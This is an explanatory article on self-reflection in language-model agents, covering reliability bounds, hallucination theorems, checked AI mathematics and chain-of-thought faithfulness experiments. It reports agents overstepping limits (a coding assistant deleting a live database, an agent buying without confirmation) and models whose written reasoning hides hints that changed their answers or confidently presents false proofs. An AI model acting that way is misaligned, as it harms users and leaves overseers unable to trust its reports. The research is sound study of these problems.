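# Textual self-reflection in language-model agents: missing guarantees, bias and inconsistency

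## What is textual self-reflection, and what would count as a guarantee?

Textual self-reflection, or reflection for short, is text that a language model writes to assess its own reasoning, its answer or a past attempt at a task, and then reads as input. Developers use it to improve a model's results without retraining the model. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the most popular forms of reflection in *Reflexion*. They acknowledged that the method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no "formal guarantee for success".

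They also expected the method to improve as models did. That was reasonable, but improvement does not provide the guarantee they had said was missing. Better models make errors rarer. With a guarantee, the user knows how rare the errors are, or that a particular output contains none, and under what conditions this holds.

### How a model writes and how an agent acts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the software running it usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. A comment such as "step 3 is wrong" is generated the same way as step 3 itself, and a second attempt from the same starting point may produce "step 3 is fine" instead.

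A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Because each token depends on the text before it, this text can change the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was an early example.

An agent is a language model in a loop that lets it take actions, such as calling tools, and see their results. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes one turn of the loop as two equations:

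aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first, the model π chooses the action aₜ from the current input xₜ, the goals gₜ and whatever the function R retrieves from the memory Mₜ. In the second, the function U updates the memory with the input, the action, the environment's response oₜ and any reward rₜ. A reflection enters memory through U and comes back through R, so text that the agent wrote at one step becomes part of the input to a later decision. Du points out that, as a result, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

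A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to finish. The evaluator is the part of the agent that judges whether the run succeeded. It may be a program, a person or another call to a language model.

### Where reflection occurs

Reflection can occur inside a single answer, in a second pass over a finished answer, or in lessons an agent stores for later runs.

Within an answer, self-reflection looks like a change of mind partway through the chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a sudden rise in the word "wait" during the training of a precursor called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the rewards in that training depended on the accuracy and format of the output, so they did not directly reward sound self-criticism. The word "wait" may not mean that the model is checking its work. *Understanding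 R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found similar wording in the base model's answers to 500 mathematics questions, before any of this reinforcement learning. The wording became more frequent in R1-Zero, but it did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

Much of this text does not change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that the reasoning models it examined produced between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, and that these tokens improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. The paper calls a reflection "confirmatory" if it leaves the answer unchanged, whether that answer is right or wrong.

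A second pass starts after the model has written a complete answer. The model critiques this draft, revises it, and may repeat both steps several times. *ScRPO* (2025) describes this as the typical pattern and adds that the same model often both writes and judges the answer. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) makes a corresponding distinction between "step-level" reflection, during the reasoning, and "response-level" reflection, after a full response.

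The gap between draft and critique is useful because the agent can get outside information before it writes the critique. If it runs the draft program and reads the error message, it has external feedback, meaning information about the output that the model did not produce itself. If it only rereads the draft, any revision is intrinsic self-correction. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes internal feedback, which most commonly comes from the agent's own model, from signals from the environment. A separate "critic" in a diagram of an agent may still provide only internal feedback. In Reflexion, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one model can fill the different roles using different prompts.

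The longest-lasting reflections are stored lessons, which the agent writes after a run, keeps in what researchers call reflective memory, and reads before later runs. Agents store these lessons because raw logs are hard to learn from. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes the logs as full of hallucinations, logical errors and failed attempts. Reflection is supposed to filter these out, but the filter is usually a language model too.

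An example from Shinn and colleagues shows that an agent's reflection can be useful even when part of it is doubtful. In a text-based simulation of a household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, but took the mug to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried to switch one on there. Afterwards it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next run it went to desk 1 and succeeded. The note about the lamp's location was correct and useful, but the diagnosis is doubtful. The log of the first run suggests that the agent failed because it lost track of the lamp, not because it looked for the objects in the wrong order, and the success of the second run doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

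### Reflection as a summary of experience: Generative Agents

Agents can also draw lessons from events other than failures. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by the version of GPT-3.5 then used in ChatGPT, and gave each a running record of what it observed. The model rated every record for importance from 1 to 10 (tidying a room got a 2, asking someone out an 8). A character reflected once the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day.

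The model first read the 100 latest records and proposed three questions that the records could answer, such as what a student named Klaus was passionate about. The software then fetched the records relevant to each question, and the model drew general conclusions from them and cited its evidence. For example, it concluded that Klaus is dedicated to his research, citing records 1, 2, 8 and 15. These conclusions went into the same memory as the observations. Later reflections could build on earlier ones, so a character ended up with a tree of inferences in which only the lowest level consisted of things it had observed.

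Reflection improved the characters' answers. When a user asked whom Klaus would choose to spend an hour with, the version with raw observations picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus kept meeting in passing. The version with reflections picked Maria, who shared his interest in research. One hundred people ranked the characters' interview answers, and the full design scored higher than the same design without reflection, at 29.89 against 26.88 on a rating scale borrowed from competitive gaming.

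Those people ranked believability, which suits a simulated town but is a poor stand-in for correctness. Park and colleagues also found that characters embellished their memories. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was running for office, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. The citations under each conclusion help a human reader trace such embellishments, but no step in the design checks whether the cited records support the conclusion before it enters the memory.

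### Proofs, bounds and track records

An assurance about an agent may be a proof, a statistical bound or a good track record. Only the first two are guarantees, because only they come with stated conditions.

Suppose an agent writes a program that sorts lists, together with a formal proof that the result is always in order and always contains the original items. A proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid steps of logic, accepts the proof. The user can then conclude that the program sorts every possible list correctly, including those that nobody will ever try. This holds however unreliable the model that wrote it was, because the user has to trust the checker and the specification (the exact statement of what "correct" means) instead of the model. The proof does not establish that the user needed a sorted list, and it has no bearing on the agent's next program.

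Many agent tasks, such as answering a complaint or choosing a supplier, have no specification exact enough to prove an output correct. Tests are a common but much weaker substitute for proof, especially when the model writes them. On one Python benchmark, Shinn and colleagues found that about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong.

A statistical bound applies to an agent's failure rate, not to a single output. Suppose the agent fails on a task with unknown probability p, and testers observe n runs with no failures. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n. The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, or 1% after 300 runs. The claim holds if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will be given in use, the runs are independent, and the agent in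 use is the same as the one tested.

Reflective memory makes those last two conditions hard to meet. Every new lesson changes what the model reads on the next run, so the agent changes during the test, and a single lesson can shift many later runs in the same direction. Testers can freeze the memory, which restores the conditions but stops the agent from learning. Or they can count a whole history, say from an empty memory to the hundredth run, as one trial, which makes the test a hundred times as long.

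*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with older safety-critical fields. The strictest level of one international standard in those fields requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the arithmetic above, supporting the 1-in-100,000 figure would take around 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure. Even with such a bound, a user cannot tell whether a particular output is one of the rare bad ones.

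A track record is a benchmark score, or a year of use without complaints. It may rest on the same raw figures as a bound, but it lacks an argument that future tasks will resemble those already tried. A good record is a fair reason to expect an agent to cope with similar work, and it is the kind of evidence that exists for Reflexion, but it puts no upper limit on failures. Rabanser and colleagues list agents that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

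An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first always fails on the same fifth of the tasks and succeeds on the rest, while the second has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by running each task repeatedly, taking its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The first agent scores 1, the maximum, and the second scores 0.36. A user who has found which tasks the first agent fails can avoid giving it those tasks, but can't do the same with the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

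### Bias and inconsistency

An agent is biased when its decisions depart systematically, in one direction, from what the available evidence supports. It is inconsistent when it makes different decisions on the same task and evidence, or when a decision contradicts its own stated reasons.

Bias and inconsistency can occur separately. For example, two agents might estimate repair costs for an insurer, using a file that supports a figure of $1,000 for a damaged car. The first agent has stored the lesson that garages always charge a fifth more than the file suggests, so it answers $1,200 on every run and is biased but consistent. The second has no such lesson. On half of its runs it comments that its first figure looks low and answers $1,200, and on the other half it comments that the figure looks high and answers $800. Its answers are inconsistent, but they are unbiased because they average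 $1,000.

On any single run, both agents are $200 off. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such cases with a standard formula in which error equals bias squared plus variance, where variance measures how far the answers scatter around their own average. Both agents have a mean squared error of 40,000, which comes entirely from bias for the first and entirely from variance for the second. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Hägele and colleagues estimate it for real models by asking a fixed model the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, because a single answer isn't enough to tell whether its error comes from bias or variance.

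The remedies also differ, because averaging many runs would correct the second estimator but not the first. Reflection can add to bias through a stored lesson that shifts every run the same way, or to inconsistency through new comments that push each run in a different direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a general reason to expect inconsistency, warning that a system that pursues a changing target is prone to instability and oscillation.

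Error-incoherence does not measure the other kind of inconsistency, in which an agent's decision does not match its stated reasons. An agent could contradict itself in the same way on all 30 runs and still score a perfect 0. The household agent with the mug contradicted itself in a small way. Its lesson was to find the lamp first and then the mug, but on the run that succeeded, it took the mug first.

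## Why can a language model not guarantee its own reasoning?

Nothing checked whether the reasoning behind the household agent's lesson about the lamp was sound before the lesson entered its memory. A stronger model would probably have written a better lesson, but its reasoning would also have gone unchecked. Training does not directly reward valid reasoning, and text generation does not test for it.

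### What training rewards

Training usually has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. This makes passages in the collection more probable, whether they are valid arguments or fallacies. Models still learn a good deal of sound reasoning this way, because people write a lot of it down.

In the second stage, post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. But a model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. Training on many fractions would discourage this method, so rewarding answers favours sound reasoning on average. However, a shortcut that works on almost every training problem can survive and later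 fail on an unusual one. Developers can reward individual steps instead, but then a person or another model has to judge each step and may misjudge it.

Scoring also encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns more on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

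If mistakes carry no penalty, an agent that reports that it could not find a proof scores no better than one that makes up a false proof. One remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

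### Nothing checks each step

A language model writing a chain of thought has no equivalent of a proof checker. If line 4 doesn't follow from line 3, the model generates line 5 anyway, with the faulty line as part of its input. The probability the model assigns to a line reflects how well the line fits the text so far, and invalid steps can fit very well, as many common algebra mistakes do.

A developer can prompt the model to review line 4, and the review may well catch the mistake, but nothing checks the review either.

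### How errors build up over many steps

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step of a task right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of completing all 100 steps without an error, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

This calculation leaves out error recovery. Suppose the model reviews every step and repairs a share c of the wrong ones. If it repairs half of them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance that all 100 steps end up right rises to 61%. But a review can also spoil steps that were right. If it spoils a share f of those, the error rate per step after the review is

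0.01(1 − c) + 0.99f

Right steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even with a small f, a review can add more errors than it removes. A review that repairs 90% of the wrong steps but spoils 1% of the right ones leaves an error rate of 1.09%. The chance of getting every step right is then 33%, slightly worse than with no review.

Errors in real reasoning are also unlikely to be independent. A model tends to make several mistakes on a problem it has misunderstood and few on one it has understood. For the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more tasks error-free. Suppose the model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half, for an average of 99%. It then completes 53% of the 100-step tasks without an error, instead of 37%.

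| Assumption about the 100 steps | Chance that all are right at the end |
|---|---|
| 99% reliable, independent errors, no review | 37% |
| Review repairs half of the wrong steps | 61% |
| Review repairs 90% of the wrong steps | 90% |
| Review repairs 90% of the wrong steps and spoils 1% of the right ones | 33% |
| No review; 99.9% reliable on half the tasks, 98.1% on the rest | 53% |

Errors are harder to correct when a model's reasoning and its review are prone to the same mistakes. If a misunderstanding caused the error, the model may repeat that misunderstanding during review and approve the faulty step. Review could therefore repair the smallest share of errors on the tasks where the model makes the most.

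The figures in the table are calculated, not measured on any model, and they describe reasoning chains without mistakes rather than correct answers. A model can make a mistake that doesn't affect its conclusion, or reach a correct conclusion by luck.

Compounding errors also don't prove that models must fail at long tasks. OpenAI's model worked for about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If that work had needed 10,000 steps, each 99% reliable, with independent errors and no recovery, the chance of success would have been about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The model produced a proof that passed a formal check, so at least one of those assumptions must be badly wrong for work of this kind.

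### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result about base models, meaning models after pretraining and before post-training. The proof relates generating valid text to the task of recognising it. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, then imagine a test. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. To turn the base model into a classifier, they count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If this classifier gets a share errᵢᵢᵥ of the items wrong (the subscript stands for "Is it valid?"), then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

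err ≥ 2·errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often training texts exceed the probability threshold and how often the model's texts do. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with realistic text.

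For example, nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so a model that has never seen that birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones and will usually be wrong if it answers. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues about such arbitrary facts implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it is a good estimate of how much is missing from the data.

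The figure is approximate because the exact bound also subtracts 2/364, δ and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the bound is roughly 18% minus δ. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is about 90%, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of that version becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of statements missing from it, although an additional assumption removes this problem.

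The theorem shows that even perfect training data would not make a base model free of errors, but it does not set a minimum error rate for the agents people use. Post-training can change a model's calibration, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) are inevitable only for base models. Reasoning can also remove some errors. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

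### Can anyone eliminate hallucination completely?

Some authors argue that every language model must hallucinate. The simplest argument, which appears in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, is that a model that gives every string a positive probability also gives false strings a positive probability. This is correct but not very informative for users, since the probability could be one in a trillion.

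A diagonal argument applies to any list of models. It pairs each model with a different question and defines the correct answer as something other than the answer that model gives, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. Improving a model does not avoid this, because the same argument applies to a list that includes the improved model. But the question a model gets wrong may be one that nobody would ever ask, and the argument counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

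Kalai and colleagues object on similar grounds. They describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" whenever neither applies. Such a system never hallucinates, but it is of little use as a general assistant. They also cite work by other theorists showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. An agent's developer can therefore reduce false statements by letting it abstain more often, but the agent will then complete less work. None of these proofs gives an error rate for a particular agent on a particular kind of task.

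### What a chain of thought makes possible

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In a single pass, they can therefore perform only a fixed number of sequential operations, however long the problem is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that can count how many of their inputs are on.

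Suppose a model is given a long list of swaps between pairs of cups, five cups in all, and has to say where each cup ends up. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, this problem lies outside TC⁰, so no single transformer could solve it in one pass for lists of every length. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and use that text to work out the next order.

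According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that transformers with a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as some fixed power of the input's length. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

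These results explain why extra written reasoning, including reflection, could help a model solve problems that it can't solve in one pass. But they concern idealised transformers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, the precision of the network's arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input length. The proofs also show only that suitable weights (the numbers that determine a network's behaviour) exist. They don't show that training will find these weights, or that a trained model will write down the state of the computation correctly. If the model writes down the wrong order of the cups after swap 12, it will apply every later swap to the wrong order.

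The limit on a single pass concerns lists of unlimited length, so a large model might still handle every list its users actually give it.

### Capability without a guarantee: OpenAI's mathematics

Models have become very good at mathematics, and software can check some of their results, so the field shows the difference between capability and guarantee. In First Proof, a test from February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their proofs were correct. The organisers found that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently gave proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is "hard to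 establish without expert review".

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks each logical step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

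The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The errors were correlated, because a single sign error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs.

These corrections don't show that the model is bad at mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Readers can judge those results only by the model's track record.

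Asking another model doesn't settle whether the reasoning is correct. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) put one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already publicly available, and got a reply describing it as "a serious hallucination". That critique may be right or wrong, and someone has to check the mathematics to find out.

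The checker provides the assurance for a formalised result. OpenAI's earlier release of ten results, in August 2026, included Lean proofs for all of them. Quartz (2026) reports that these proofs did not contain "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step.

That assurance can rest on more than one piece of checking software. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which quantities are hard to compute. The proof passed three independently built checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

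A proof checker verifies only the statement written in its formal language, which may differ from the claim in the paper. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed to have found the exact limit on how fast any algorithm can multiply large matrices. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the paper covers algorithms that use division, but the Lean proof covers only those that don't.

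Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a different mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work, where the Lean code did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code did contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the guarantee covers the proof in the code, and the one in the paper needs a separate check.

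Even a correctly stated theorem may be less useful than it sounds. OpenAI also claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve certain search problems much faster than trying the possibilities one by one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. He also calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

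Most reflections include nothing a proof checker could verify. For example, "I should have looked for the lamp before the mug" is a claim about what would have happened on a different run, and neither the agent nor its developer has the formal description of the household needed to prove it.

### But people offer no guarantees either

People also lack a built-in proof checker and make confident mistakes. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and several of the company's researchers repeated the claim. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't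 know of a solution.

It would therefore be unfair to reject an agent merely because it can't prove its reasoning is sound. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than a person on the same work, with the same checks, it may well be the better choice. But this doesn't justify relying on the agent's assessment of itself. Mathematicians send a proof to referees, and other people try to use the result, even when the author has reread the proof and found it convincing. In the Erdős case, an outsider corrected the claim.

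Agents also differ from people in ways that make outside checks more important for them. Kalai and colleagues note that students bluff in exams too, but learn outside school that expressing uncertainty is valuable, while most evaluations of language models still penalise it.

Human reviewers' mistakes also tend to be more independent than those of two copies of the same model. Suppose two human reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors will get past both. Two copies of the same model have the same training, and if they share all their blind spots, the second will catch nothing the first missed.

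Models can also produce work faster than people can review it. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found it overwhelming just to go through the summaries of OpenAI's manuscripts, which filled about 40 pages. Readers could take their time with those manuscripts, but an agent can act on a reflection seconds after writing it, before anyone has had a chance to check it.

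## Does a written reflection report what drove the decision?

A reflection can mislead an agent because its reasoning is unsound or because it gives a false account of why the agent acted. The second is a failure of faithfulness, which is how accurately written reasoning reports what produced a decision. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. If an agent misreads a price, picks a supplier on that basis and writes "I chose the cheapest", it has made a mistake but reported its reason faithfully.

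### Why a reflection is not a record

An ordinary program can log a variable's value as it uses it, but a model writes its reflection afterwards, as new text, in response to a prompt such as "Why did the last attempt fail?" The model is likely to produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the true one, because the training data contain many examples of people explaining their decisions.

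The model's earlier choices depended on its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and a written log does not contain them. The model can still draw on activations from earlier positions if the reflection continues the same text, but it has only the log's words to work from if the developer copies the log into a new prompt, as in Reflexion.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs, so their explanations of themselves are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Experiments on introspection suggest that models do have a little access, but it is unreliable.

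Researchers can't yet read the full cause of a model's decision from its activations, so they can't check a reflection against that cause. They mostly test faithfulness by changing something that should affect the decision and seeing what happens to the answer and the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced one test in 2023 of whether a model's written reasoning reports what drove its answer. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say B, then asks it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that an expert believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Turpin and colleagues found that such hints changed models' answers while the chains of thought gave other reasons.

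Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

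Young also scored the same runs by a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods often disagree:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
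| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because a keyword search counts any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues', a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some answers would also have switched to the hinted option by chance, and in those cases leaving the hint out of the reasoning was accurate. None of these percentages is therefore a definitive measure of a model's faithfulness.

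The hint about an earlier conversation is the most relevant to agents because it resembles what an agent reads in its own reflective memory. By either method, the reasoning did not acknowledge this hint in roughly a third or more of the cases where it had changed the answer.

The final answer is a poorer record of what drove the decision than the reasoning is. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An agent that reflects on its past answers without the reasoning behind them will often lack the relevant fact.

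Reflections on successful runs may be especially incomplete. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent with the same tendency would credit its own reasoning for successes that came from hints.

A chain of thought can leave out a hint without lying about it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. The paper sampled many chains of thought per question and measured how the chance of finding at least one faithful chain grows with the number of samples. With the professor hint, that chance came close to 90% at 16 samples for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two models.

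Part of that growth is arithmetic. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it 89% of the time. An agent usually writes only one reflection. If that reflection omits the decisive factor, whatever the reason, the agent can't act on that factor.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on plainly worded questions, because planted hints are artificial. They generated 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no, and sampled ten responses to each question from 15 models.

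A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly about hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 trials. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 trials, though the correct answer was yes. In the response shown in the paper, it ignored hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument looks like an honest attempt to answer the question when read alone.

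Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question could also explain the results, by affecting which facts the model recalls. They consider rationalisation more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's activations before the reasoning began. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test only detects reasoning that leads to contradictory answers, so it doesn't show how common other kinds of unfaithfulness are.

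### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer never changed, the model had probably settled on it before writing the reasoning.

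The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions.

The experimenters also replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one problem, the model had to take 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was plainly using the text. Across the tasks, this test largely agreed with the results from cutting the text.

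On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that larger models can often answer such questions without the reasoning. This points to a limit of the test, which measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A model may describe its reasons accurately in text it didn't need, or leave something out of text it did need. Lanham and colleagues note that they had no independent view of the model's real process to check the text against.

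*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) condenses the cutting test into one score:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p)

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability the model gives its answer after reading only the first k tokens, and p is the probability after reading all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart pₖ and p are, and the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. A score of 0 means the chain made no difference at any point.

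Cutting a reasoning chain also disrupts its usual format, which could change the answer by itself. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this by replacing the missing half with neutral text of equal length. With that control, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest effect on whether a model intervened or abstained.

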